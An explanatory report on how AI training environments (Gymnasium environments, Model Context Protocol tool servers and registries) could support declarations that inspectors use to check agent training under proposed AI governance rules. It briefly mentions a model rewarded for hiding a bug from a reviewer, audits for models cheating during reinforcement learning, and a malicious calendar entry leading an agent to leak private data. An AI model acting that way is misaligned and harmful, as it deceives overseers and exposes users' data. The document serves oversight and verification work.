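# Declaring agent training through standard environment interfaces and registries

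## What a declaration of agent training would state

A declaration of agent training lists, for an inspector, every environment an AI developer used to train a given model. An environment is the software a model acts in during training, such as a code repository with a command line, a copy of a shopping site, or a simulated spreadsheet. Developers use environments to turn language models, which only produce text, into agents, which carry out work over many steps with little supervision. Some proposals for governing AI would permit models that serve as tools but prohibit or tightly license highly capable general agents. An inspector enforcing such a rule would want to know what a developer had trained a model to do, and a list of the model's training environments is one direct way to find out.

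### How a model learns from an environment

For example, a small programming library might be stored in a git repository, a folder that keeps the history of its code. At one point in that history, a bug makes three of the library's tests fail. A developer packages the repository at that point with an operating system and a shell, the text window where programmers type commands. This package is the environment, and it determines which actions the model can take and what each one does. The task consists of a prompt, which asks the model to fix the bug, and a grader, which runs the test suite at the end and returns 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. Barber and Denain, who interviewed people at AI labs and environment companies for the research institute Epoch AI, describe coding environments in much the same way.

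A program called the harness runs the attempt. It sends the model the prompt and a description of the shell. The model writes a command, such as one that lists the files, and the harness runs it in the environment and returns the result. After dozens of these exchanges, the model stops and the grader scores the attempt. A rollout is the record of the whole attempt, including the model's outputs, the environment's responses and the score.

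The trainer is a separate program that uses scored rollouts to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. One common approach compares several attempts at the same task. If three of eight attempts pass, the average score is 0.375. In a simple version of the method, the trainer subtracts that average from each score, so a passing rollout gets +0.625 and a failing one gets −0.375. It then adjusts the weights to make the outputs in passing rollouts more likely and those in failing rollouts less likely. If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every difference is zero and the task doesn't change the weights. *Qwen-CUA* (2026), which describes training for computer use, filters for this by keeping only tasks that the model solved at least once, but not every time, in eight trial runs. It then samples twenty new rollouts of each task it uses.

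Agent training, or agentic reinforcement learning, trains a model by reward on tasks in which it acts over several steps. The harness and the trainer need not share code. In *AgenticRoboRL* (2026), where the model plans for robots, a program records the input and generated text of each call the harness makes to the model, without changing the harness's tools, prompts or control loop. A trainer can therefore work from text and scores alone, but its records then identify the environment only if someone adds a label.

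An entry in a declaration has to describe the task as well as the environment, because a description of the environment alone would omit what the developer rewarded. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) defines an environment as a triple $\langle S, A, P \rangle$: the possible states, the available actions, and a function $P(s' \mid s, a)$ giving the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. A task adds $\langle R, \rho_0, \gamma, H \rangle$: a reward function, a distribution of starting states, a discount factor that sets how much later rewards count, and a horizon at which the attempt ends. One environment can host any number of tasks, so a developer could use the same repository and shell to reward a model for fixing a bug or for hiding one from a reviewer.

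The industry uses the word "environment" more loosely. Barber and Denain report that coding environments often hold a single task each, while one simulated spreadsheet program may support hundreds. A developer who trains on five thousand repositories could list five thousand environments or one, so the number of entries means little unless the declaration defines what counts as one environment.

### The rule to be enforced

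Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, traces the most acute risks to systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence, and proposes basing regulation on that combination. Developers of a system strong in all three would need a national authority to approve their safety plan before training, and by default would be strictly liable for harm, even without fault. A system strong in two would need registration before training. The proposal would also prohibit training runs above $10^{27}$ arithmetic operations until an international agreement lifted the cap. Developers could avoid strict liability by showing that a system is "passive", meaning that it can barely act, or carry out complicated work of many steps, unless a person takes part and stays in control, "even under modest modification". A model that cannot act alone today therefore still counts as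 strongly autonomous if someone could easily modify it to do so, and Aguirre grants that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that couldn't be modified this way.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes building a system called Scientist AI instead of agents. The paper divides agency into affordances (the range of actions open to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence, and argues that removing any one of these would prevent most ways of losing control. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence. It would estimate the probability that an answer is true, given a question and a fixed body of data, and its training would adjust only its own parameters, with no feedback from the outside world. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, an agent raises its reward by changing its surroundings. The paper sets out a research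 plan and drafts no statute, but an inspector could use this distinction to ask any developer whether they rewarded a model for the results of its actions.

Neither text asks developers to list their training environments, and Aguirre relies mainly on accounting for computing power. Such a list could help an inspector judge whether a developer was training an agent to be both autonomous and general. An environment that rewards a model for finishing a two-hundred-step office job is evidence of training for autonomy. That isn't enough on its own, because both proposals leave room for narrow agents such as self-driving cars. Generality shows only across the whole list. Ten driving simulators may train behaviour as autonomous as a mixture of browsers, code repositories and company inboxes would, but the two lists point to very different products. An inspector judging generality therefore depends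 heavily on the list being complete.

A developer can also produce an agent without agentic reinforcement learning, for example through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate chosen examples. Barber and Denain found that labs use environments for this too, by keeping successful rollouts as examples. *SKT* (2026) describes such a pipeline. A teacher model attempts a task through a harness. The pipeline discards each rejected rollout and starts again in a fresh workspace. The first rollout to pass two validators becomes training data. A declaration limited to reinforcement learning would omit every environment in that pipeline, so it has to cover environments that generated training examples as well as those that generated rewards.

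A model can also become an agent without a training environment. Bengio and colleagues point out that a plain language model can pursue a goal if its user writes the goal into the prompt and wraps the model in suitable software, known as scaffolding. They concede that someone could turn their own Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do next and carrying out the answers. Even a good list of environments would not reveal that possibility, because it is evidence about how a developer trained a model. A regulator applying Aguirre's definition of "passive" would still have to test what the model can do.

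### Three claims in one list

A developer who signs a declaration makes three claims:

1. Each entry is accurate: it truly describes the environment it names.
2. The listed environments were the ones used to train this model.
3. The list is full: it leaves out no environment used in training.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the checking of AI agreements along similar lines. For a party's declared uses of computing power, verifiers would check that models were produced as claimed and that the declared models, data and code have the required properties. They would separately check that no undeclared uses exist. The scheme fits environments closely but imperfectly, because it concerns projects that occupy thousands of AI chips for months, and a short round of fine-tuning in one unlisted environment could be far smaller.

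Suppose a developer sells a model as an accountant's tool and declares ten training environments: eight simulated spreadsheets, a document search and a tax calculator. The developer used all ten and no others, but one of the spreadsheets also gave the model a web browser with live internet access, which its entry omits. The list is complete and belongs to the right model, but the inspector still misjudges what the model learned to do. Running a copy of the environment could expose the omission.

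Suppose all ten descriptions are true, but the developer never trained the agent in the tax calculator and added it to make the product look more specialised. An inspector could not discover this by studying the ten packages and would need records of the training run.

Or suppose the descriptions are true and the developer used all ten environments, but also trained the model in an eleventh, built in-house, where it managed a simulated company for hundreds of steps. The ten packages and their rollouts might contain no trace of the eleventh.

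A single act can also make more than one claim false. If the developer lists version 1.2 of a spreadsheet environment but trains in version 1.4, the entry may describe version 1.2 perfectly, but the declaration wrongly includes that version and omits version 1.4.

Real lists would include more than ten environments. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes regular audits of the model's reinforcement learning. Every one to three days, its developers checked between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions across 147 environments for faults and signs of cheating by the model.

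Fullness is the hardest of the three to establish, and the difficulty is not specific to AI. Harack, Trager and colleagues observe in *Verification for International AI Governance* that a party can show an inspector that something exists far more easily than it can prove that nothing else like it does. They describe three ways inspectors deal with this. Inspectors base their work on declared items, which are limited in number and come with concrete claims. They also look for omissions and inconsistencies. Where a necessary input, such as computing power, is finite and known, they account for as much of it as they can, which leaves less for hidden activity. If the ten environments account for 95 per cent of the computing power in a training run, anything unlisted has to fit in the remaining 5 per cent, which limits the amount of hidden training but not what the model could have learned from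 it.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states use nuclear material peacefully, separates the correctness of a state's declaration from its completeness. In an article for the IAEA (2003), Richard Hooper, who managed the reform of its inspections, explains that the older system worked well for declared material but had limited means of finding anything undeclared. In the early 1990s, inspectors discovered a secret weapons programme in Iraq. The agency's board responded in 1997 with a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, that gives inspectors wider access and more information.

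According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, 137 states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force in 2024. The International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities in 75 of them. For another 61, it could conclude this only about declared material because it was still evaluating whether undeclared material existed. The agency's inspectors can also take environmental samples to detect the physical traces uranium leaves, whereas a deleted software environment may leave no traces outside the developer's own records.

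### Formats built for reuse

Much of what an entry would need already exists in some form. Researchers publish environments with a common interface, a fixed set of calls that a harness or trainer uses to interact with them. Gymnasium is the best-known such interface. Programs called tool servers offer tools to models through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol. Public hubs give environments names and version numbers and let anyone download them.

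Developers created these standard interfaces and registries for purposes other than declaring agent training. *GlyphBench* (2026), a collection of game-like tasks for language models, follows Gymnasium's convention so that researchers can apply one training and evaluation procedure to tasks with different rules. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) explains that many training frameworks keep environments inside the trainer's own code, which makes it hard to track versions, compare variants in controlled experiments, or accept outside contributions. Its Environments Hub, an open registry, addresses this by packaging each environment as a separate module, with a standard entry point and the option of fixing the exact versions of the other software it needs.

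These features would be useful to an inspector, who also wants to obtain a named version and run it. But as of December 2026, no one appears to have published a proposal to build declarations of agent training on them. The nearest ideas concern models rather than environments. Aguirre describes "attested training", a cryptographic proof that particular code, data and computing power produced a model, and Harack and colleagues include a registry of models among their possible mechanisms. Using environment formats and registries for declarations is untried and has an obvious weakness. Researchers can share and rerun environments without anyone recording which models trained in them, and developers can choose to publish nothing.

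## Reading a Gymnasium environment and its registry entry

Gymnasium began as OpenAI Gym, a Python library that OpenAI released in 2016. *OpenAI Gym* (Brockman, Cheung et al., 2016) describes a collection of environments that share one interface, so that researchers could compare learning algorithms on Atari games, simulated robots and the board game Go. OpenAI put little work into the library after its release, and by late 2020 nobody was maintaining it. Volunteers took over in early 2021 and later, as the nonprofit Farama Foundation (2022), announced Gymnasium as the version they would maintain from then on. By that time, people had installed Gym more than 43 million times.

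### Two calls and five values

A Gymnasium environment is a Python object with two main functions, `reset` and `step`. Calling `reset` puts the environment in a starting state and begins an episode, which is one attempt from start to finish. It returns an observation, which is what the model sees, and `info`, a dictionary of diagnostic details. The caller can pass `reset` a seed, a number that fixes the environment's random choices.

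Seeds would be useful to an inspector because, if the environment's code is sound, the same seed and the same actions should reproduce the same episode. According to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Release Notes*, resetting the Lunar Lander environment did not always clear the old simulated world, so episodes that should have matched could differ. The maintainers fixed this in version 3 of that environment.

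Calling `step` carries out one action and returns five values:

1. `observation`: what the model sees next.
2. `reward`: a number that scores the action.
3. `terminated`: true if the episode has reached an end that belongs to the task, such as success or failure.
4. `truncated`: true if the episode stopped for an outside reason, usually a time limit.
5. `info`: diagnostic details, such as the separate parts of the reward.

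Older versions of Gym returned a single `done` flag in place of `terminated` and `truncated`. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* explains why the maintainers split it. Many algorithms learn from an estimate of the reward still to come. One common method, Q-learning, moves its estimate towards

$$y = r + \gamma\,(1 - d)\,\max_{a'} Q(s', a'),$$

where $r$ is the reward just received, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $Q(s', a')$ is the estimated future reward for taking action $a'$ in the new state $s'$, and $d$ is 1 if the episode terminated and 0 otherwise. Suppose the best estimate is 10 and $\gamma$ is 0.9. An algorithm that mistakes a time limit for a real ending drops 9 points from the target.

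The termination and truncation flags affect what a model learns. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski et al., 2024) gives the example of a race over a fixed number of laps. If crossing the line terminates the episode, a driver loses nothing by crossing it on course for a crash. If crossing the line only truncates the episode, the driver learns to drive as though the race would continue, which is slower but safer.

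Brockman and colleagues standardised the environment and left the agent undefined so that users could write agents in any style. As a result, nothing passed through `reset` or `step` identifies the model that is acting.

### Action and observation spaces

Each environment also has an action space and an observation space, which define the valid actions and observations. Towers and colleagues list five basic kinds of space: arrays of numbers, single integers, sequences of binary values, sequences of integers, and text. Developers can combine these, for example in a dictionary that holds an image and a sentence.

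The Farama Foundation's *Taxi* documents a small environment in which a taxi collects a passenger on a five-by-five grid and drives to one of four destinations. Its action space is `Discrete(6)`: four moves, a pick-up and a drop-off. A correct delivery earns 20 points, an illegal pick-up or drop-off costs 10, and every other step costs 1. This short program runs one episode:

```python
import gymnasium as gym

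env = gym.make("Taxi-v4")
obs, info = env.reset(seed=7)
over = False
while not over:
    action = model.choose(obs)   # any program that returns 0 to 5
    obs, reward, terminated, truncated, info = env.step(action)
    over = terminated or truncated
env.close()
```

The observation space is `Discrete(500)`, so the model receives a single integer. When the taxi is in row 2 and column 3, the passenger is waiting at location 2 and the destination is location 3, the integer is $((2 \times 5 + 3) \times 5 + 2) \times 4 + 3 = 271$. The action and observation spaces specify 6 possible actions and 500 possible observations, but they don't indicate that the environment involves a taxi.

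### Names and version numbers

`Taxi-v4` is an environment identifier. Identifiers have the format `[namespace/](name)[-v(version)]`, in which the namespace and version are optional. In `ALE/Pong-v5`, the namespace is `ALE`, for the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari games. A developer calls `register` with an identifier and the location of the environment's code, and Gymnasium stores both in a record called an EnvSpec. When someone calls `make` with that identifier, Gymnasium finds the record, loads the code and starts the environment. If the caller leaves out the version, `make` uses the highest one registered, so a declaration that listed only "Taxi" could refer to different environments in different years.

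Towers and colleagues explain that, by convention, maintainers raise an environment's version number whenever they change how it behaves. In its launch announcement, OpenAI described each new number as "defining an entirely new task", because subtle differences in the rewards or available actions can greatly alter a task's difficulty.

Gymnasium's simulated robots show why scores from different versions of an environment are not comparable. These environments run on MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and give the robot a bonus for staying "healthy", which can mean keeping its body within a certain range of heights. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* lists an error that version 5 corrected, in which earlier code gave this bonus at every step, even when the robot was unhealthy. If the bonus is one point per step and a robot falls over after 200 steps of a 1,000-step episode,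 the old code gives 1,000 bonus points and the new code gives 200 for the same movements. The version would matter even to an inspector who isn't comparing scores, because the two versions reward different behaviour.

The versioning convention does not guarantee that an environment's description is accurate. In June 2025, the maintainers gave Taxi an optional rain setting, in which the taxi moves as intended 80 per cent of the time, veers left 10 per cent of the time and veers right 10 per cent of the time. They reasonably kept the name `Taxi-v3` because the setting was off by default. In April 2026, they released `Taxi-v4` because the rain setting had not worked as documented. A developer who trained a model with the setting on between those dates, and copied the documentation into a declaration, would have unknowingly given the inspector a false description.

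An environment's behaviour can also change when its own code does not. When MuJoCo moved to version 3, the block the robot pushes in `Pusher-v4` turned out to be lighter than air, and the maintainers had to disable that environment for newer versions of the simulator. Smaller differences are routine. According to the Farama Foundation's documentation, MuJoCo's exact behaviour shifts slightly between versions because of the order in which it performs arithmetic.

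Different version numbers can also refer to identical packages. The Farama Foundation's *Release Notes* for Minigrid, a set of grid-based environments, warn that the published packages numbered 2.5.0 and 3.0.0 are identical because of a mistake.

### EnvSpec as a declaration entry

An EnvSpec contains what Gymnasium needs to start an environment. The table below gives each field's definition from the Farama Foundation's source code and, in the last column, an assessment of the field as part of a declaration.

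| Field | What it holds | Value to an inspector |
|---|---|---|
| `id` | The identifier, which Gymnasium splits into `namespace`, `name` and `version` | A label for the entry, as reliable as the developer's version numbering |
| `entry_point` | The location of the code, or a function that creates the environment | Leads to the code but cannot reveal whether it has changed |
| `kwargs` | Settings passed to the environment at the start | Can expose important options, though some settings only point to other files |
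| `additional_wrappers` | The name, location and settings of each extra layer of code around the environment | Useful, because a wrapper can alter observations, actions or rewards, but there is no version number |
| `max_episode_steps` | The number of steps before truncation | Some evidence of how long the model worked alone, unless the caller overrode it |
| `nondeterministic` | Whether the same seed and actions can lead to different observations | Indicates whether a replay should match, if the developer set it correctly |
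| `reward_threshold` | The score at which a model counts as having learnt the environment | Little, because it leaves out how the model earns the score |
| `order_enforce` | Whether Gymnasium checks that `reset` comes before `step` | None about content |
| `disable_env_checker` | Whether to switch off Gymnasium's automatic check of the interface | None about content |
| `vector_entry_point` | The location of code that runs many copies at once | Reveals a separate implementation that the inspector may also need to read |

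The most serious weakness is that `entry_point` gives only the location and name of the environment's code, so the code can change while the entry stays the same. For example, if a developer registers an office simulator with the entry point `acme_envs.office:Inbox`, Gymnasium loads that file and uses whatever is named `Inbox`. If the developer later adds a live web browser to the file, every field of the EnvSpec can stay the same. A content hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, would change with the code, but EnvSpec has no field for one.

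Settings have a similar weakness. The Farama Foundation's announcement of the version 5 robots shows how to load a commercial four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1, into `Ant-v5` by giving the path to a different model file. The EnvSpec would then contain that path but not the robot's design. Wrapper records have the same problem. In the foundation's *Release Notes* for an earlier version, the maintainers proposed giving wrappers version numbers, as they do environments, because details of a wrapper's code can change how well an agent performs. The wrapper records in the current source code still have no version field.

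A developer can export an EnvSpec as text, which would make it easy to attach to a declaration. The export fails with an error if the entry point is a function rather than a string giving the code's location. A successful export omits the action and observation spaces, which are attributes of the running environment, and does not describe the grader. An inspector would need the code to learn about the spaces or the grader.

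### A registry inside one program

Gymnasium's registry is a dictionary in the memory of one running program, not a public catalogue, and it disappears when the program ends. Two companies can each register `Office-v1` for unrelated environments without anyone's permission. If a program registers the same identifier twice, Gymnasium logs a warning and replaces the first record with the second.

Even a copy of this dictionary taken during training would be a poor list of training environments. It would include environments that the program could have started but never did, such as Taxi and the other built-in examples. It could also omit environments that were used in training, because a developer can pass `make` an unregistered EnvSpec, or skip `make` and construct the environment directly with `env = Inbox()`. An environment constructed directly has working `reset` and `step` functions, but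 its `spec` attribute is empty by default. An empty `spec` need not be a sign of evasion, since in 2025 the maintainers adapted one of their own wrappers to support environments without a spec.

The original Gym came closer to keeping a record of use. Brockman and colleagues attached a monitor to every environment by default that tracked each `step` and `reset`. Gymnasium's current `make` function doesn't add one, so developers who want a log have to set one up themselves.

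### One interface for a quiz and a computer

The Farama Foundation's *Env*, the reference page for the interface, allows an environment to have "arbitrary behind-the-scenes dynamics". The consequences are easiest to see in code, such as this environment, which presents one addition question and ends after the answer. The first release of Gym also included environments for adding multi-digit numbers.

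```python
import string
import gymnasium as gym
from gymnasium.spaces import Text

TEXT = Text(max_length=100_000, min_length=0, charset=string.printable)

class Quiz(gym.Env):
    action_space = observation_space = TEXT

    def reset(self, seed=None, options=None):
        super().reset(seed=seed)
        self.a, self.b = self.np_random.integers(10, 100, size=2)
        return f"What is {self.a} + {self.b}?", {}

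    def step(self, action):
        correct = action.strip() == str(self.a + self.b)
        return "", float(correct), True, False, {}
```

The next environment gives the model a whole computer. Each action is a command, and each observation is the computer's output. The task is the earlier example of a programming library with failing tests. The function `start_machine` is a placeholder for the developer's own code that starts a fresh copy of a prepared computer.

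```python
class Shell(gym.Env):
    action_space = observation_space = TEXT

    def reset(self, seed=None, options=None):
        super().reset(seed=seed)
        self.machine = start_machine("library-with-bug")
        return "Make the failing tests pass.", {}

    def step(self, action):
        if action == "submit":
            return "", float(self.machine.tests_pass()), True, False, {}
        return self.machine.run(action), 0.0, False, False, {}
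```

The quiz and shell environments both take and return text, and both give a reward of 1 for success. A developer could register them as `acme/Task-v0` and `acme/Task-v1`, with entries that differ only in ID and entry point. But the quiz trains a model to give a single answer, while the shell can train it to explore files, write programs and, if the machine has a network connection, use the internet. OpenEnv, a newer format for language-model environments, keeps the same `reset` and `step` calls, so its interface doesn't show what an environment trains a model to do either.

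If an environment conforms to Gymnasium, an inspector knows how to operate it. One inspection program could start every environment on a list, send it actions, and log the rewards and endings. For Taxi, that program could try all six actions in each situation it reached and build a fairly complete record of how the environment behaves. The same approach would reveal very little about a text environment. Gymnasium can generate random valid actions, but a random string of characters will almost never be a command that opens a web page. To find the browser hidden in the accountant's spreadsheet, an inspector would have to suspect it was there and write a command to test for it, or read the source code.

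## Reading a Model Context Protocol tool server

A tool server, which offers tools to models through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), must list those tools when asked. An inspector can't get such a list from a Gymnasium text environment.

Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). In December 2025 the company donated it to the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation fund that Anthropic, Block and OpenAI co-founded. The foundation's board decides on budgets and new projects, but MCP's own maintainers still control its technical direction (Model Context Protocol, 2025). By July 2026, developers were downloading MCP's main software libraries almost half a billion times a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

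### Listing and calling tools

The harness contains an MCP client, which exchanges short structured messages with the server. The server may run on the same computer or at a web address. Suppose the accountant's spreadsheet from the earlier example is a tool server. The client sends a request called `tools/list`, and the server replies in the format that Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) sets out:

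```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "tools": [
      {
        "name": "write_cell",
        "description": "Write a value into one cell of a workbook",
        "inputSchema": {
          "type": "object",
          "properties": {
            "workbook": { "type": "string" },
            "cell": { "type": "string" },
            "value": { "type": "string" }
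          },
          "required": ["workbook", "cell", "value"]
        }
      },
      {
        "name": "open_url",
        "description": "Open a web page and return its text",
        "inputSchema": {
          "type": "object",
          "properties": { "url": { "type": "string" } },
          "required": ["url"]
        }
      }
    ],
    "ttlMs": 300000,
    "cacheScope": "public"
  }
}
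```

Each tool has a name, a description in ordinary language, and an input schema, which states what information a call must contain. The harness passes all this to the model. When the model chooses a tool, the client sends a `tools/call` request:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "write_cell",
    "arguments": { "workbook": "wb_81c", "cell": "B7", "value": "1250" }
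  }
}
```

The server runs the tool and returns the result, with a flag that marks errors. The client passes the result to the model, which can then make another call.

In this example, a single request reveals the web browser that the developer left out of the declaration. The schemas also give an inspector enough information to write valid calls, so one program could test tools on many servers. Servers that run at all seem to follow the schema format well. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) got 195 randomly chosen servers running and found no fatal schema errors in the 2,766 tools they listed.

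### Recording a tool list

The current specification dates from 28 July 2026, and the next is due on 30 March 2027, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) roadmap. Before the July specification, a client and server could open a session, and the tool list could differ between connections. An inspector could therefore have received a shorter list than the training harness did, even from a server that complied with the specification.

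The July revision removed sessions (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). A server's tool list must no longer vary between connections or change as a side effect of other requests. Servers should also return tools in a consistent order, which makes it easier to compare two recorded lists or their content hashes.

A record of the list should include the date, the version of the specification and the permissions the harness had. The specification allows the list to change over time, and the `ttlMs` value above suggests that a client can reuse this one for only five minutes. The list may also depend on the caller's authorization, so an inspector with a read-only account might never see the `write_cell` tool that the harness used. Even with these details, the inspector is relying on the server to follow the rule, because a client cannot see what the server sends to others.

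The protocol's roadmap includes work on "progressive discovery", in which clients would learn about tools as they need them instead of loading the full catalogue first. An inspector might then have to explore a server to get a complete list of what it offers.

### Missing parts of a training environment

MCP standardises actions and their results, which is only part of what a training environment needs. It has no equivalent of Gymnasium's `reset`, nor any other standard command that restores the whole server to a chosen state. If a model deletes a workbook in one rollout, the workbook stays deleted in the next unless the developer restores it. A server can keep work separate by issuing an identifier, such as `wb_81c`, that the model includes in later calls. The trainer could then start each rollout with a new workbook.

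MCP doesn't define a reward either. The error flag only shows whether a call failed, so a model that writes the wrong total in cell B7 gets the same successful result as one that writes the right total. The protocol also doesn't mark the end of an episode or supply prompts paired with graders. It has an extension called Tasks, but this handles long-running tool calls.

In Luo and colleagues' notation, a tool list describes the available actions $A$ and gives some clues about their effects $P$, but omits the reward $R$, the starting states $\rho_0$, the discount factor $\gamma$ and the horizon $H$. A developer who trains a model with a tool server has to add these in the harness or trainer, or use one of the formats that add rewards to MCP-style tools.

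The existence of a tool server is also poor evidence that anyone trained a model on it. Figma, for example, runs a server that lets agents work on its customers' designs. A customer's agent and a developer's training harness could send such a server the same calls. Under the July specification, clients should identify themselves in every request, a feature Gymnasium's interface lacks. But the client chooses its own name, which identifies the software and not the model using it. Even a complete log of calls wouldn't show whether a trainer later used the results to change a model's weights.

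A tool list doesn't show how independently the model worked, either. The specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, but the application using the model determines whether anyone can. The same spreadsheet server could support a tool that is "passive" in Aguirre's sense, with an accountant approving each change, or an agent that closes a company's books alone.

### The MCP Registry

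The official MCP Registry is a public catalogue of tool servers. Publishers describe each server in a file called `server.json`. An invented entry for the spreadsheet, modelled on an example in the Model Context Protocol documentation, might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "io.github.acme/ledger-tools",
  "title": "Ledger Tools",
  "description": "Read and edit accounting workbooks",
  "version": "1.2.0",
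  "packages": [
    {
      "registryType": "npm",
      "identifier": "@acme/ledger-tools",
      "version": "1.2.0",
      "transport": { "type": "stdio" }
    }
  ]
}
```

The `packages` field directs users to npm, a separate site that hosts the code. The `stdio` setting means the server runs on the user's computer. An entry for a remote server gives a web address instead.

Publishers must prove that they control the name they use. The Model Context Protocol working group that runs the registry lists three methods: logging in through GitHub, adding a record to a domain's settings, or placing a file on the domain's website. The registry also checks ownership of the package, according to Glama's (2026) copy of its requirements. These checks solve a problem with Gymnasium, where two companies can both register `Office-v1`, but they don't establish that the publisher has described the server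 truthfully.

Under the Model Context Protocol versioning rules, each publication needs a unique version string, and nobody can edit that version's metadata afterwards. The registry rejects strings that look like version ranges but otherwise accepts any format. Publishers cannot currently delete their servers. If a declaration named version 1.2.0 of Ledger Tools, an inspector could retrieve the description the developer published under that number.

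The registry is not yet a dependable archive. It opened as a preview in September 2025 with no guarantee that its data would last, and according to its documentation, data resets are still possible. The working group's charter, written in April 2026, includes no date for the finished version. Maintainers can also remove entries for spam, malicious code or impersonation (Model Context Protocol, 2025). An inspector would therefore need to keep a separate copy of every entry a declaration cites.

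The registry grew from 3,510 active servers at the end of April 2026 to 18,966 three months later (Bharti, *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, 2026). In August, Kraishan counted 21,643 servers (*Same Name, Different Server*, 2026), and Afsar's census included 24,135.

Even the larger August figure leaves out much of what is publicly available. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) reports collecting 45,340 entries from MCP World, a catalogue run by the Chinese company Baidu, and 30,136 from MCP Market, a Canadian one. Companies can also run private servers without listing them anywhere.

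Many of the listed servers don't work. Afsar tested a random sample of 400 servers that run locally and come from npm, and only 48.8 per cent completed the opening exchange that MCP then required. 37.5 per cent never started, and 13.3 per cent failed because they needed credentials. An inspector may be unable to run a server from its registry entry alone, even if the developer had it working during training.

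### Changes after publication

The registry stores descriptions of servers, not their code, and those descriptions don't include the tools. Kraishan examined all 72,606 version records in the August snapshot and found no tool definitions, because the registry's format has no place for them. An inspector reading the Ledger Tools entry would learn that it edits workbooks but not that it includes `open_url`. In an earlier Model Context Protocol roadmap, the maintainers write that a registry has no standard way to find out what a server does without connecting to it. They are developing a metadata file called a Server Card to address this.

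The published descriptions change too. Kraishan compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers that had more than one, and found that the description, packages or remote addresses had changed for 51.1 per cent. Kraishan classes 40.6 per cent as having changed "silently", because the meaning or destination changed while the identifiers stayed the same. For most of these servers, the description had been rewritten, perhaps only to improve the wording.

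A more serious change affected 370 servers, or 4.2 per cent, which kept their registry name but moved a remote address to a different host. Kraishan expects that most were routine migrations. The registry records the new address in a new version, so a declaration that gives only the server's name might lead an inspector to the wrong host. Including the version string would identify the right one.

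Bharti reports much lower percentages than Kraishan, mainly because Kraishan's exclude servers with a single version. Bharti found that 11.9 per cent of servers already in the registry changed some part of their entry within 30 days, and 3.3 per cent changed their descriptions. After 89 days, about 19 per cent had changed some part of their entry. The 4,547 servers that Kraishan found to have changed make up 21 per cent of the whole registry, which is close to Bharti's 89-day figure. Changes are concentrated, with 5 per cent of servers producing 61 per cent of them.

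Neither study observed what the tools did. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded how 59 tools on 16 published servers responded to a set of valid inputs, then repeated the test eleven times over eleven weeks, ignoring details such as timestamps that vary naturally. Seven tools gave different responses although their servers' version numbers had not changed. Three of the seven did so after the researchers reinstalled the same versions. A package whose version is fixed may still install different versions of other software or read online data that has changed.

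A content hash of the tool list would not catch changes like these, because a tool can behave differently while its name, description and schema stay the same. Comparing responses can catch them, but only if the test inputs trigger the altered behaviour. If a change affects one input in twenty, 32 random tests have about a 19 per cent chance of missing it. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues replaced ten tools with altered versions that had the same descriptions. Comparing responses to 64 random inputs exposed eight. The other two passed every time because their responses matched the originals on every recorded input.

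Remote servers are harder to identify exactly, because the operator can replace the program behind a web address without publishing a new version, and an inspector has no package to download and compare. The server may also disappear. *Exposed by Design*, a 2026 security study of servers on the open internet, confirmed 464 servers in a scan and found 193 of them unreachable about three days later. A developer who trained a model on a remote server may be unable to reproduce that environment even when willing to help.

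### What a tool list reveals

Despite these limits, a tool list gives an inspector a readable account of the actions a model could take, which Gymnasium's action space often doesn't. If the model in an accounting product had access to `run_command`, `open_url` and `send_payment` during training, the inspector would know to ask about its ability to run commands, browse the web and move money. Even if the payments were simulated, the model could have learned how to make them.

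Model Context Protocol (2026) also describes four optional labels that servers can give their tools. They indicate whether a tool only reads data, whether its changes may be destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it reaches outside systems. Without labels, clients should assume that a tool can make destructive changes and reach outside systems. Many servers omit the labels, and a label can be false, so labels are more useful for finding contradictions than for ruling out risks. For example, an inspector should question an `open_url` tool labeled as not reaching outside systems.

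The inspector also needs to know which tools the model had at the same time. Researchers have shown that a malicious calendar entry can lead an agent to leak private data if the agent can both read the calendar and run code. The inspector could not see that combination from either tool list alone. A harness can connect to several servers and may have built-in tools that appear on none of their lists, so an entry should cover every tool available during the task.

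The number of tools is a poor measure of how general an agent is. Two hundred tools for filling in tax forms may allow a narrower range of actions than a single shell. Even `write_cell` could be broader than it looks, because some spreadsheet programs have formulas that fetch data from the web. Inspectors should pay most attention to tools that accept commands, program code, formulas or web addresses, and find out what limits the developer placed on them.

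## Choosing among environment formats and hubs for language models

Gymnasium returns rewards and the Model Context Protocol lists tools, but neither does both, so each covers about half of what an inspector would want to know about a language model's environment. Since 2025, several companies and research groups have released formats that combine tools, tasks and graders. These formats differ in how much an author must write down and in how easily an environment's code can change without a new name or version.

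In *The ultimate guide to RL environments*, Kolavi, Tunstall and colleagues (2026) compared six of these formats by building the same environments in each. They work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, datasets and small web applications. They found that all six formats could reproduce the same environment, but that no standard protocol yet existed for connecting language models to environments.

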